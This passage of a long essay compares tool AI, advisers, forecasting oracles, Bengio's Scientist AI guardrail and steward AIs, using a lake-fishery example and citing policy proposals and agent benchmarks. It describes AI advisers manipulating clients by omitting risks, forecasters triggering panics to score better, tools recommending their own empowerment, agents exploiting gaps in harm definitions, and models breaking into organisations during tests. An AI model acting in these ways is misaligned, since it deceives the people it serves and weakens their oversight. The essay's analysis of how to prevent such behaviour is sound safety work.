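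This undermines the comparison with Google Maps, but a program can run a strong search without acting. It could look for a 20-move solution for years without affecting anything outside the computer. Whether a search stays harmless depends on what the program can do while searching.

Explaining the plan is also difficult. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which could tell a player to move a pawn, but whose reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. His other example is an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, when no human can work out whether the protein will fold as the AI predicts. People who follow such advice have to take it on trust. If a council signs an hourly schedule for forty pumps that none of its members understands, the AI effectively controls the lake.

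People's approval therefore gives more protection when a plan is easier to check. Anyone can try a 20-move solution on a real Rubik's Cube, and a laboratory can make a protein and test it on cells. A ten-year plan for a lake is harder to check because some of its faults may not show until near the end.

Designers could require the AI to make its plans understandable, but then they have to score its explanations. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports with near certainty that the patient will die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers instead score how good the outcome is, the AI may score higher by telling people falsehoods that lead them to a good outcome. Yudkowsky concluded that an instruction to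 only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics.

The example shows that Karnofsky's tool is safe only if nothing in its design or training rewards the user's reaction to its report. This doesn't quite refute Karnofsky, because his tool scores actions and not that reaction. Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

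### Advice that doesn't push

Drexler agreed that an adviser optimised for results would have a reason to manipulate its clients, because advice has no effect unless somebody follows it. It would at least misrepresent the costs and risks. His solution is to score advice by the results it would have if the client accepted it.

Suppose the lake yields 30 tonnes of fish under the present plan and would yield 50 under a new one that would also make the water cloudy. The council is less likely to adopt the new plan if the adviser mentions the cloudiness.

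| Adviser's report | Chance of adoption | Expected catch | Catch if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the cloudy water | 0.4 | 38 | 50 |
| Leaves it out | 0.9 | 48 | 50 |

An adviser scored on the expected catch scores 10 tonnes higher if it keeps quiet. Drexler's adviser scores 50 whether or not it keeps quiet, so it gains nothing by making the council more likely to agree.

An adviser scored on the average catch when its plan is adopted can sometimes score higher by proposing a worse plan. Suppose a good plan lands 85 tonnes when fish are plentiful and 45 when they are scarce, for an average of 65, and a worse plan lands 75 and 35. If the adviser can word the worse plan so that the council adopts it only when fish are plentiful, that plan scores 75. Designers can prevent this by scoring what would happen if the council had to adopt the plan whatever the season.

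Even then, the condition removes only the adviser's incentive to influence the council's choice. The adviser can still raise its score by exaggerating a warning if this makes the crews work harder after the council has adopted the plan, because the catch then rises. The adviser may also recommend a plan that meets the stated aim in a harmful way. Drexler accepts that avoiding this depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

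Drexler would have advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, so that nobody has to combine these into a single score. An option belongs on the list if no other option is better in every respect. He expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders usually have time to choose. Missile defence and high-speed trading are exceptions because even a short delay can be harmful.

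Scoring each piece of advice correctly doesn't help if customers choose the adviser that flatters them, and Drexler warns that competition between developers often favours such advisers.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A system that only makes forecasts can still affect what it forecasts. Suppose the lake AI publishes the probability that the fish stock will collapse this year. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, the anglers ignore it and the true risk is 10 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, they rush to catch what they can before the fishery closes, and the risk rises to 95 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 95 per cent are then both accurate once people have read them.

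Rewarding an AI for accuracy can favour the forecast that ruins the lake. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty for a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10 per cent forecast and 0.0475 for the 95 per cent one. The AI scores better by starting the panic because that makes the result easier to predict.

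Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If the council closes the fishery whenever the forecast reaches 50 per cent, the risk might fall to 5 per cent after a high forecast and stay at 60 per cent after a low one. No published forecast would then be accurate.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to influence events. A random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle earns a reward only on those occasions. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In the first example, it would forecast 10 per cent and gain nothing from causing a panic. Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact design similarly uses a start signal that sometimes fails.

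However, the oracle can learn only from erased forecasts. If the device erased one annual forecast in a hundred, the town would score about one per century, so the method suits questions that people can ask often. It also doesn't work for advice, since nobody can try out a plan that nobody has read. Nor does it help a council that needs to know what will happen after it publishes a warning, because the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

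### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove the incentive from training. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* described it as a system that makes predictions but cannot take independent action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

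Bengio and colleagues trace the danger in current models to two parts of their training. Models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to lack this kind of feedback, which can teach a model to flatter its users. Bengio and colleagues call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer asked for.

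Before training, software would convert all the data into statements that are either true or false. It would enter direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a true record of what the society claimed in 2025. At the lake, the software would enter an oxygen reading as a fact and a boat owner's boast about the fishing as something the owner said.

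The predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could account for a record, and must always include the claim itself among them. If anglers, a vet and a newspaper all report dead trout, the simplest explanation is that trout are dying. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than a separate story for each speaker would. They want experiments to test this assumption, particularly in subjects where nearly all the data consist of things people have said. If it holds, users could ask whether the lake is healthy, not just what a person would say about it.

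**The target of training.** The predictor's answers should match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by combining some starting assumptions, called the prior, with all the data. Suppose low oxygen and disease are at first equally likely to be killing the trout. The sensor has an 80 per cent chance of giving a low reading if the cause is oxygen, and a 20 per cent chance if it is disease. After a low reading, the posterior probability of low oxygen is

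(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Scientist AI would do this for every model of cause and effect that language and computer code can express, with simpler models starting out more probable. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, the correct answer to question y in context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training error is zero only if the predictor Q agrees with Pₙ on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because the prior and the data fully determine its answers. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. No computer could calculate the whole posterior, so a real predictor would only approximate it.

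**Consequence-invariant training** never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, but the events that follow its own answers never feed back into the same training run. Developers can add those events to the data for a later run, as ordinary records. They must not test several versions on the public and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that could favour a version whose forecasts start panics.

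The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ. Suppose the lake's level starts at its normal mark and moves up or down a centimetre a day, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. If up and down are otherwise interchangeable, any upward push the predictor gives at 3 centimetres below normal must have a matching downward push at 3 centimetres above. To steer the level to 5 centimetres above normal, it would have to push upwards in both places, which the symmetry forbids. But it could still steer the level back to normal, because that target is its own mirror image.

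Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior has this symmetry. They require the training process to respect it too, although a partly trained predictor may not have it. They concede that this requirement would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

**Choosing what to publish.** Separate software, the scaffold, decides which answers to release. For the collapse forecast, it looks for a probability q that the predictor would still give if it knew that q was about to be published:

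q = Q(collapse | publish q).

Both 10 and 95 per cent satisfy this, and the scaffold can use a written rule that people can audit to choose the less harmful one. If no forecast satisfies it, the scaffold can publish the closest one. In the example where the council closes the fishery, the closest forecast is just under 50 per cent, about 10 points too low. Unlike Armstrong's oracle, this system takes its readers into account, but it uses a visible rule to choose between possible futures instead of leaving the choice to the predictor.

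### Withholding dangerous answers

The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. Designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

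Suppose H is the poisoning of the lake, and somebody asks whether a certain dose of a chemical would kill all the fish. Answering would raise the probability of H from 0.1 to 1 per cent, an increase of about 2.3 in log-odds. If the threshold α is 0.5, the system withholds the answer. It would release a routine catch forecast that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.101 per cent, because the log-odds would increase by only 0.01.

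Small increases can accumulate, as they can under an impact penalty. If 300 answers each added 0.01, the probability of poisoning would rise to about 2 per cent without any answer coming near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total risk from all the answers, but do not specify how to divide it among them. Like most impact penalties, the guardrail also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false if people rely on the system's answers.

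### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Even with a sound target, training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm and so lets dangerous answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, as judged by the ideal posterior. Their main theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

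Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior overall. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the networks are random, before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

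The first number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. A single blind spot could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once, as it could with critics that are copies of one model. If 1 per cent of predictors had this blind spot, R would be at least 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error.

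The whole safety argument needs several assumptions:

| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error | The argument from coordination, which nobody has yet established for a specific scenario |
| Training does not make them much more common | The absence of any reward for consequences |
| Training produces only predictors that random initialisation could also have produced | None beyond stating it as a condition |
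| Nobody chose the prior or the data to steer events | A design requirement that leaves deliberate attacks on the data out of the analysis |
| The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Something to check or assume for each use |
| Every choice outside the predictor follows explicit, audited rules | A design requirement |

The inequality follows in a few lines if training has a fixed limit C and stays within what initialisation could produce. The other assumptions are there to make the bound small or to connect it to real safety. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar errors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) fairly describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly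 stated conditions, but this conclusion depends mostly on those conditions.

A simpler result does not depend on the limit on training. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But we can conclude little from this about a predictor whose training stops well before that point.

### What the design leaves open

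The paper contains no experiments and gives no method for meeting its requirements for preparing the data. Separating measurements from claims may be manageable for a lake's sensors, but it would be an enormous job for everything people have written. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues think retraining one could provide useful evidence. At the launch, Bengio hoped to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a small demonstration would not be enough to supervise the strongest agents.

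The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or misuse. If a new parasite has left no trace in the data, the posterior may give it almost no probability, and the guardrail will then release advice that spreads it. A poacher could misuse honest forecasts of where the wardens will be. Bengio and colleagues also leave interactions between several predictors for later work, and they only partly solve the problem of knowledge that a network contains but never expresses in words.

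The predictor could also become part of an agent. A short program could use it to predict how many tonnes each of a million plans would land, then carry out the best one. The whole system would be an open-ended optimiser even if every answer were honest. Bengio and colleagues accept that people will build agents around the predictor. They want the agents' goals to be written in code people can inspect and the guardrail to reject dangerous actions, but their theorem does not cover the safety of such agents.

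The guardrail would then depend heavily on how its designers defined harm. Bengio and colleagues say the definition need not be perfect for their purposes, because the predictor's training doesn't push it to look for gaps. But an agent that searches a million plans for the largest catch could still find gaps in the definition, as it could in any list of forbidden side effects.

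## Whether bounded systems can compete with autonomous agents

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent, and companies may have good commercial reasons to write it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents save the time and money it takes to get a person's approval, and that they learn better than tools. If so, a town that chooses a tool instead of an agent for its lake will get worse advice as well as slower action.

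### The cost of waiting for people

The economic argument for autonomous agents relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step takes. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program could at most double the overall speed.

Human review accounts for a larger share of the delay as the AI gets faster. If an AI needs nine hours to plan a season of pumping at the lake and an engineer needs one hour to review the plan, the review takes up a tenth of the total time. If the AI needed only one hour, the review would take up half.

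| Speed of the AI | AI's time | Review | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | 12.1 times |

Reviewers can also make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Those who rely on a system may also lose the skill to check it, like drivers who always follow a navigation app.

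Customers often want a result more than advice on how to get it. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and Gwern expects them to prefer a car that drives them there.

How much a bounded system loses by waiting for people to decide depends on how often decisions are needed. A council that sets one fishing quota a year can spend a week on it and lose almost nothing. A trading firm can't wait a week, but removing people from its decisions is risky. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, whose software went wrong, and notes that with so few people involved in such trading, a fault can be hard to find before the losses mount.

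### Learning by choosing

A tool learns from the data people give it, whereas an agent can decide what to look at next. Suppose a lake is 1,024 centimetres deep and has no oxygen below a certain depth, which an AI has to find to the nearest centimetre. A probe tests for oxygen at one depth at a time. If the AI chooses the depths, it can start halfway down and halve the remaining range with each reading, so it needs only ten readings. If the depths are random, it will need roughly a thousand.

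Researchers call this active learning. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Burr Settles, which found that on a simple problem of this kind, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman level and produced positions that never occurred in those records. Records of experts also have gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A tool trained on well-run fisheries might have learned very little about a lake close to collapse.

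A short proof also shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and take more computing power to train.

Most of these examples, though, involve actions that change almost nothing outside the experiment, such as lowering a probe, choosing a training photograph or playing Go against oneself. They show that an AI learns better if it has some choice, but not that it needs an open-ended goal or the freedom to acquire more resources. A bounded service could be given the probe for an hour and limited to ten readings. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had collected for them, which suggests that an AI can become quite capable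 before it chooses anything.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a point similar to Armstrong's argument that satisficers may find it acceptable to build maximisers. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they have, so the best plan may be to let the AI do it. The tool could recommend this without wanting power, and its owner may find the recommendation sensible.

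### Drexler's reasons to expect less pressure

Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. Companies and armies compete on the quality, reliability and cost of these services, so competition alone doesn't require a self-directed agent with open-ended abilities. Drexler and Gwern disagree less than they seem to. A self-driving car is an agent, but Drexler would count driving as a service because the task is defined. They disagree more about whether people must give up control to get the speed they want.

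Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in AI research. People who participate do some of the work, so the rest of the work may have to wait for them. People who guide it set objectives and assess results. People who monitor it watch how information and resources flow, and intervene if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can run in parallel with the fast research loop, so Amdahl's law doesn't apply to them.

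But a monitor who never delays the process has to notice trouble and stop it in time, and a faster process does more damage before anyone reacts. Drexler makes his claim only about basic research, which he separates from applications. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 cast doubt on this separation, because its models broke into real organisations during tests, before anyone had used them in a product for that purpose.

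Drexler expects leaders to leave strategic decisions to people. This need not prevent a fast response, because people can approve the response in advance. The United States has spent decades revising its nuclear strategy, but that strategy still provides for immediate counterstrikes. Similarly, a council could approve a rule in March that starts the pumps within a minute if oxygen falls in July. Even in an emergency, a leader could quickly pick from a list of good options by instinct. Handing the final choice to an AI system would save little time and add a growing risk.

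This is a good argument about what leaders would want. The argument is weaker if the council always picks the first option on the list, because the council then has authority in name only, like the later advanced-chess players. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the blogger Zvi wrote that many people opposed handing the future over to AI, but that many also recognised very strong pressures to do so.

### What agents could do by late 2026

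The usual measure of autonomous work is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

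The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Agents have also rewritten very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole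 team would once have needed a year or two.

These results support Gwern's argument about speed. The Bun rewrite covered nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read, so requiring an engineer to approve every line would have removed most of the benefit. But each job was bounded. The Bun rewrite was finished when the new program did what the old one did, a freelance project has a brief and a client, and METR's tasks also have an end. This is long agentic work inside a supervised job, which is close to what Drexler proposed, and none of it shows that an AI with an open-ended goal would have done better.

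Demand for such agents is strong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of their computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

The same researchers still had plenty of work to do. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. When an agent fails more than half the time, somebody has to find the failures, so removing the reviewer saves much less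 than the table suggests.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates that agents can complete real research tasks 80 per cent of the time when the tasks are about nine minutes long for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The exact ratios depend on Naam's adjustments, but OpenAI also found that its agents did worse on real assignments than on METR's original tasks.

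Part of the reason is how researchers choose benchmark tasks. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR admits a computer can score all of its original tasks, none involves working with other agents, and few require using a limited resource carefully. Managing the lake would involve all the difficulties that these tasks leave out. METR has since added more open-ended work. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, models had improved within a year from clearly below METR's standard for this task to borderline above it, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

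Competition may be fiercest in AI research itself. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, a company that made its research wait for people could fall behind within months, so it matters greatly whether people can monitor the research effectively from outside the loop.

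### Making autonomy more expensive

Some proposals try to change which systems are profitable to build. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that developers' legal liability should rise with the autonomy, generality and intelligence of their systems. Liability would be strictest for systems high in all three, whose developers would have to pay for harm even without proof of negligence.

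This could favour a tool. Suppose an agent would save the town £1 million a year more than a tool, and its developer could charge for that saving. The agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing £200 million of damage, and the tool has a 0.1 per cent chance. If the developer always pays for the damage, the expected cost is £2 million a year for the agent and £0.2 million for the tool. The difference of £1.8 million exceeds the extra saving, so the tool is more profitable. If victims have to prove negligence and succeed one time in five, the difference falls to £0.36 million and the agent is more profitable.

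Strict liability also stops working if the developer can't pay the damages. A developer with only £50 million to lose faces an extra expected cost of £0.45 million from using the agent, which is again less than the saving. Liability would therefore need to be combined with compulsory insurance or prior approval, particularly for disasters that no company could pay for.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) goes further. It calls for off switches on powerful systems and for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. It would ban designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It would also prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Executives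 could face criminal penalties for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

The Declaration praises controllable tools but doesn't ban agents, since it lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions". It is a list of principles, so its effect would depend largely on how a law defined them. For example, a ban on self-improving AI might not cover Drexler's research loop, in which no system modifies itself but the services together keep producing better AI.

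The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, has published a Tool AI scenario in which advanced AI remains a controllable aid to human decisions. The scenario helps people picture the goal, but it can't show that competitors would refrain from building autonomous agents.

### Enforcement, rivals and easy conversion

Companies have strong reasons to resist such rules. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that laboratories make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

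The essay *llms as a planning overhang* predicts that people will build agents whatever the policy. If so, promoting tools could backfire, because the first powerful agents would find excellent planning models ready to use. The essay instead suggests speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that influential agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit. But this gives up any extra time for safety research that restricting agents might provide, and it makes sense only if restrictions are sure to fail.

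Rival states are harder to restrain than companies. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, while operational pressure gradually made human control a formality. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards. The Declaration has no mechanism to bind other countries. Drexler's argument about strategic decisions offers some reassurance, since no government gains by losing control of its own AI. But he accepts that speed favours AI control in missile defence and combat, where states are least likely to trust each other.

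A ban on agents would also be difficult to enforce because the same model can serve as either a tool or an agent. An inspector examining the lake's forecasting model could not tell whether somebody would later connect it to the pumps. Liability avoids some of this difficulty because it can fall on whoever connects the model and gives it a budget. A firm that runs a town's fishery has contracts, a bank account and a reputation, so it has reason to avoid being sued. Someone who secretly runs a downloaded model as an agent may have none of these, and the threat of a lawsuit will do little to stop them.

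## AI stewards that keep conditions within limits

A steward AI would keep local conditions within limits instead of pursuing an open-ended goal. It would do jobs that require an AI to act every day for years, which a tool that only gives advice or a service that finishes within the hour can't do.

### Staying inside the limits

Viability theory defines precisely what it means to keep conditions within limits. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded the theory, and *Viability Theory*, which he wrote with Bayen and Saint-Pierre, develops it for complex and uncertain systems in fields from biology to robotics. The designer first picks a set K of acceptable states. A policy succeeds if the system stays in K at every moment. There is no final score, so excellent results in the tenth year can't make up for leaving K in the third.

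A system can be within its limits today and still be certain to leave them later. The viability kernel excludes such states:

Viab(K) = all states in K from which at least one policy keeps the system in K for ever.

*Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez, 2009) uses this definition to study Chilean sea bass and alfonsino fisheries, with limits that cover both production and preservation.

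Suppose a stock of x tonnes in the town's lake grows by 0.4x(1 − x/1,000) tonnes a year before the boats take their catch. The town sets two limits. The stock must never fall below 200 tonnes, and the yearly catch must never fall below 84 tonnes, which the boats need to stay in business. A stock of 300 tonnes grows by 84, so the boats can take 84 tonnes every year for ever. A stock of 250 tonnes grows by only 75, so even if the boats take just 84 tonnes a year, the stock shrinks faster each year and falls below 200 tonnes in the fifth. The kernel therefore starts at 300 tonnes, because with any smaller stock every policy eventually breaks one of the limits.

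From 500 tonnes, the boats can take anything between 84 and 300 tonnes this year and leave the stock in the kernel. This allows very different plans:

| Plan | Catch in the first year | Catch in later years | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build up the stock | 84 | 84 | Rises towards 700 |
| Hold it steady | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Take more now | 300 | 84 | 300 |

All three plans stay within the limits, so the town can choose between them. An AI that maximised the total catch over ten years would leave no such choice. It would land 100 tonnes a year for nine years and then, in the tenth, all 600 tonnes in the lake. The third plan in the table leaves the town no choice of quota after the first year, because once the stock is down to 300 tonnes, the only acceptable quota is 84 tonnes.

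*A viability analysis for a bio-economic model* (Béné, Doyen and Gabay, 2000) found the same pattern in a model where the fishery must always make a profit and the amount of fishing can change only gradually. Managers have several acceptable policies well inside the kernel, but at the edge where overfishing begins, their only acceptable policy is to cut fishing as fast as they can. Beyond that edge, some fisheries can still recover after a period of losses. But if managers wait until profits turn negative to act, the collapse may be irreversible.

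Béné and colleagues contrast this with the usual economic method, which generally finds a single best path that depends heavily on the discount rate. Following that path may mean closing the fishery for a while or, if the discount rate is high enough, wiping out the stock.

The kernel shows what is possible but doesn't predict what managers will do. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) found that, during the anchovy collapse, the fishery could in theory have kept catches above the expected thresholds while conserving the fish. The theory also doesn't specify how an AI chooses among acceptable policies. Béné and colleagues point out that one can maximise profit subject to the limits. A steward built that way would still look for the most extreme plan that K allows.

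### Spirits of place

Audrey Tang's *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind by Taiwan's first digital minister, applies the idea of tending to politics. Tang wants people to remain each other's gardeners, and rejects a future in which AI, thousands of times faster than people, becomes the gardener and humanity the garden. Even a kind AI gardener would set the rules from above. Instead, many local AIs would help people tend to each other. Tang calls them kami, after the spirits in Japan's Shinto tradition that each belong to a particular river, forest or old tree. A river's kami would exist to keep the river healthy and would not try to manage the forest.

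The proposal draws on political theorist Joan Tronto's care ethics, which starts from relationships and needs rather than rules or outcomes. Tang turns it into six design principles called the 6-Pack of Care. The first four follow Tronto and form a loop, since acting on one need usually reveals another.

| Principle | Meaning | Example at the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Notice what the people closest to a problem notice | Collect reports from anglers, swimmers and people downstream |
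| Responsibility | Make commitments that others can check | Publish the limits and the name of the official who answers for them |
| Competence | Act safely, with tests, records and fallbacks | Try new pump settings in a simulation first |
| Responsiveness | Let the people affected challenge the result | Reopen the nitrate limit when swimmers complain of rashes |
| Solidarity | Make cooperation the easiest course | Share water readings with the river's steward |
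| Symbiosis | Stay local and aim for enough | Leave the next valley alone |

Tang doesn't expect kami to stay small by nature, and warns of "imperial creep" unless people engineer four kinds of limit. A cap on resources might limit the lake steward to four pumps and £2 million a year. An expiry date would end its work after, say, three years unless the town renewed it. A non-expansion pact would bar it from taking over its neighbours' work. Any wider scope would need fresh democratic authority, so the council could not simply put it in charge of the river as well.

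Two principles would govern relations between stewards. Under federation, they agree on common rules for dealing with each other. Under subsidiarity, the most local steward that can solve a problem does so. If silt from a farm upstream fills the lake, the lake and farm stewards try to solve the problem first, and a regional steward steps in only if they can't. Tang would let larger systems bring the others together temporarily, but not set permanent policy for them.

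The closest working example in the talk is ROOST, a project that lets platforms such as Bluesky and Discord train their own AI to detect child abuse material and share what they learn. Tang calls these local systems kami. With them, organisations can cooperate without one central system, but detecting this material is a much narrower job than managing a lake.

### Several thresholds at once

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar idea from post-growth economics, which rejects the pursuit of ever-higher GDP in wealthy countries. They argue that companies competing for growth are unlikely to build AI that serves human well-being, and want satisficing to replace optimising.

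O'Neill and colleagues use "satisficing" to mean meeting several thresholds at once, where a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another. Suppose the town needs 84 tonnes of fish and water that is clear to 3 metres. Catching 200 tonnes from water clear to only 1 metre would fail, whereas under a weighted sum a big enough catch could make up for the murky water. They also say that no single objective should go to an extreme once the minimums are met, but they give no rule for choosing among the remaining plans, a gap that Armstrong's satisficer also had.

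O'Neill and colleagues use Kate Raworth's Doughnut as their guide for the whole economy. Its inner ring marks the least that people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks the most that the planet can bear. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP. They don't test this, and the task would involve much more than tending existing conditions. By their own account, humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. An AI told to correct all that would have to change farming, energy and trade across the world.

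O'Neill and colleagues make more modest proposals for limiting resources. When a process becomes more efficient, people often use it more, so a more efficient pump can leave less water in the lake. A cap on total water use prevents this. For AI, they suggest capping computing power and the energy that data centres use. They would also govern AI as a commons, separate its development from profit, and favour tools over agents. These measures would ease the commercial pressure to build unrestricted agents, but they require political changes that go far beyond the design of any AI.

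### Protecting people's power to choose

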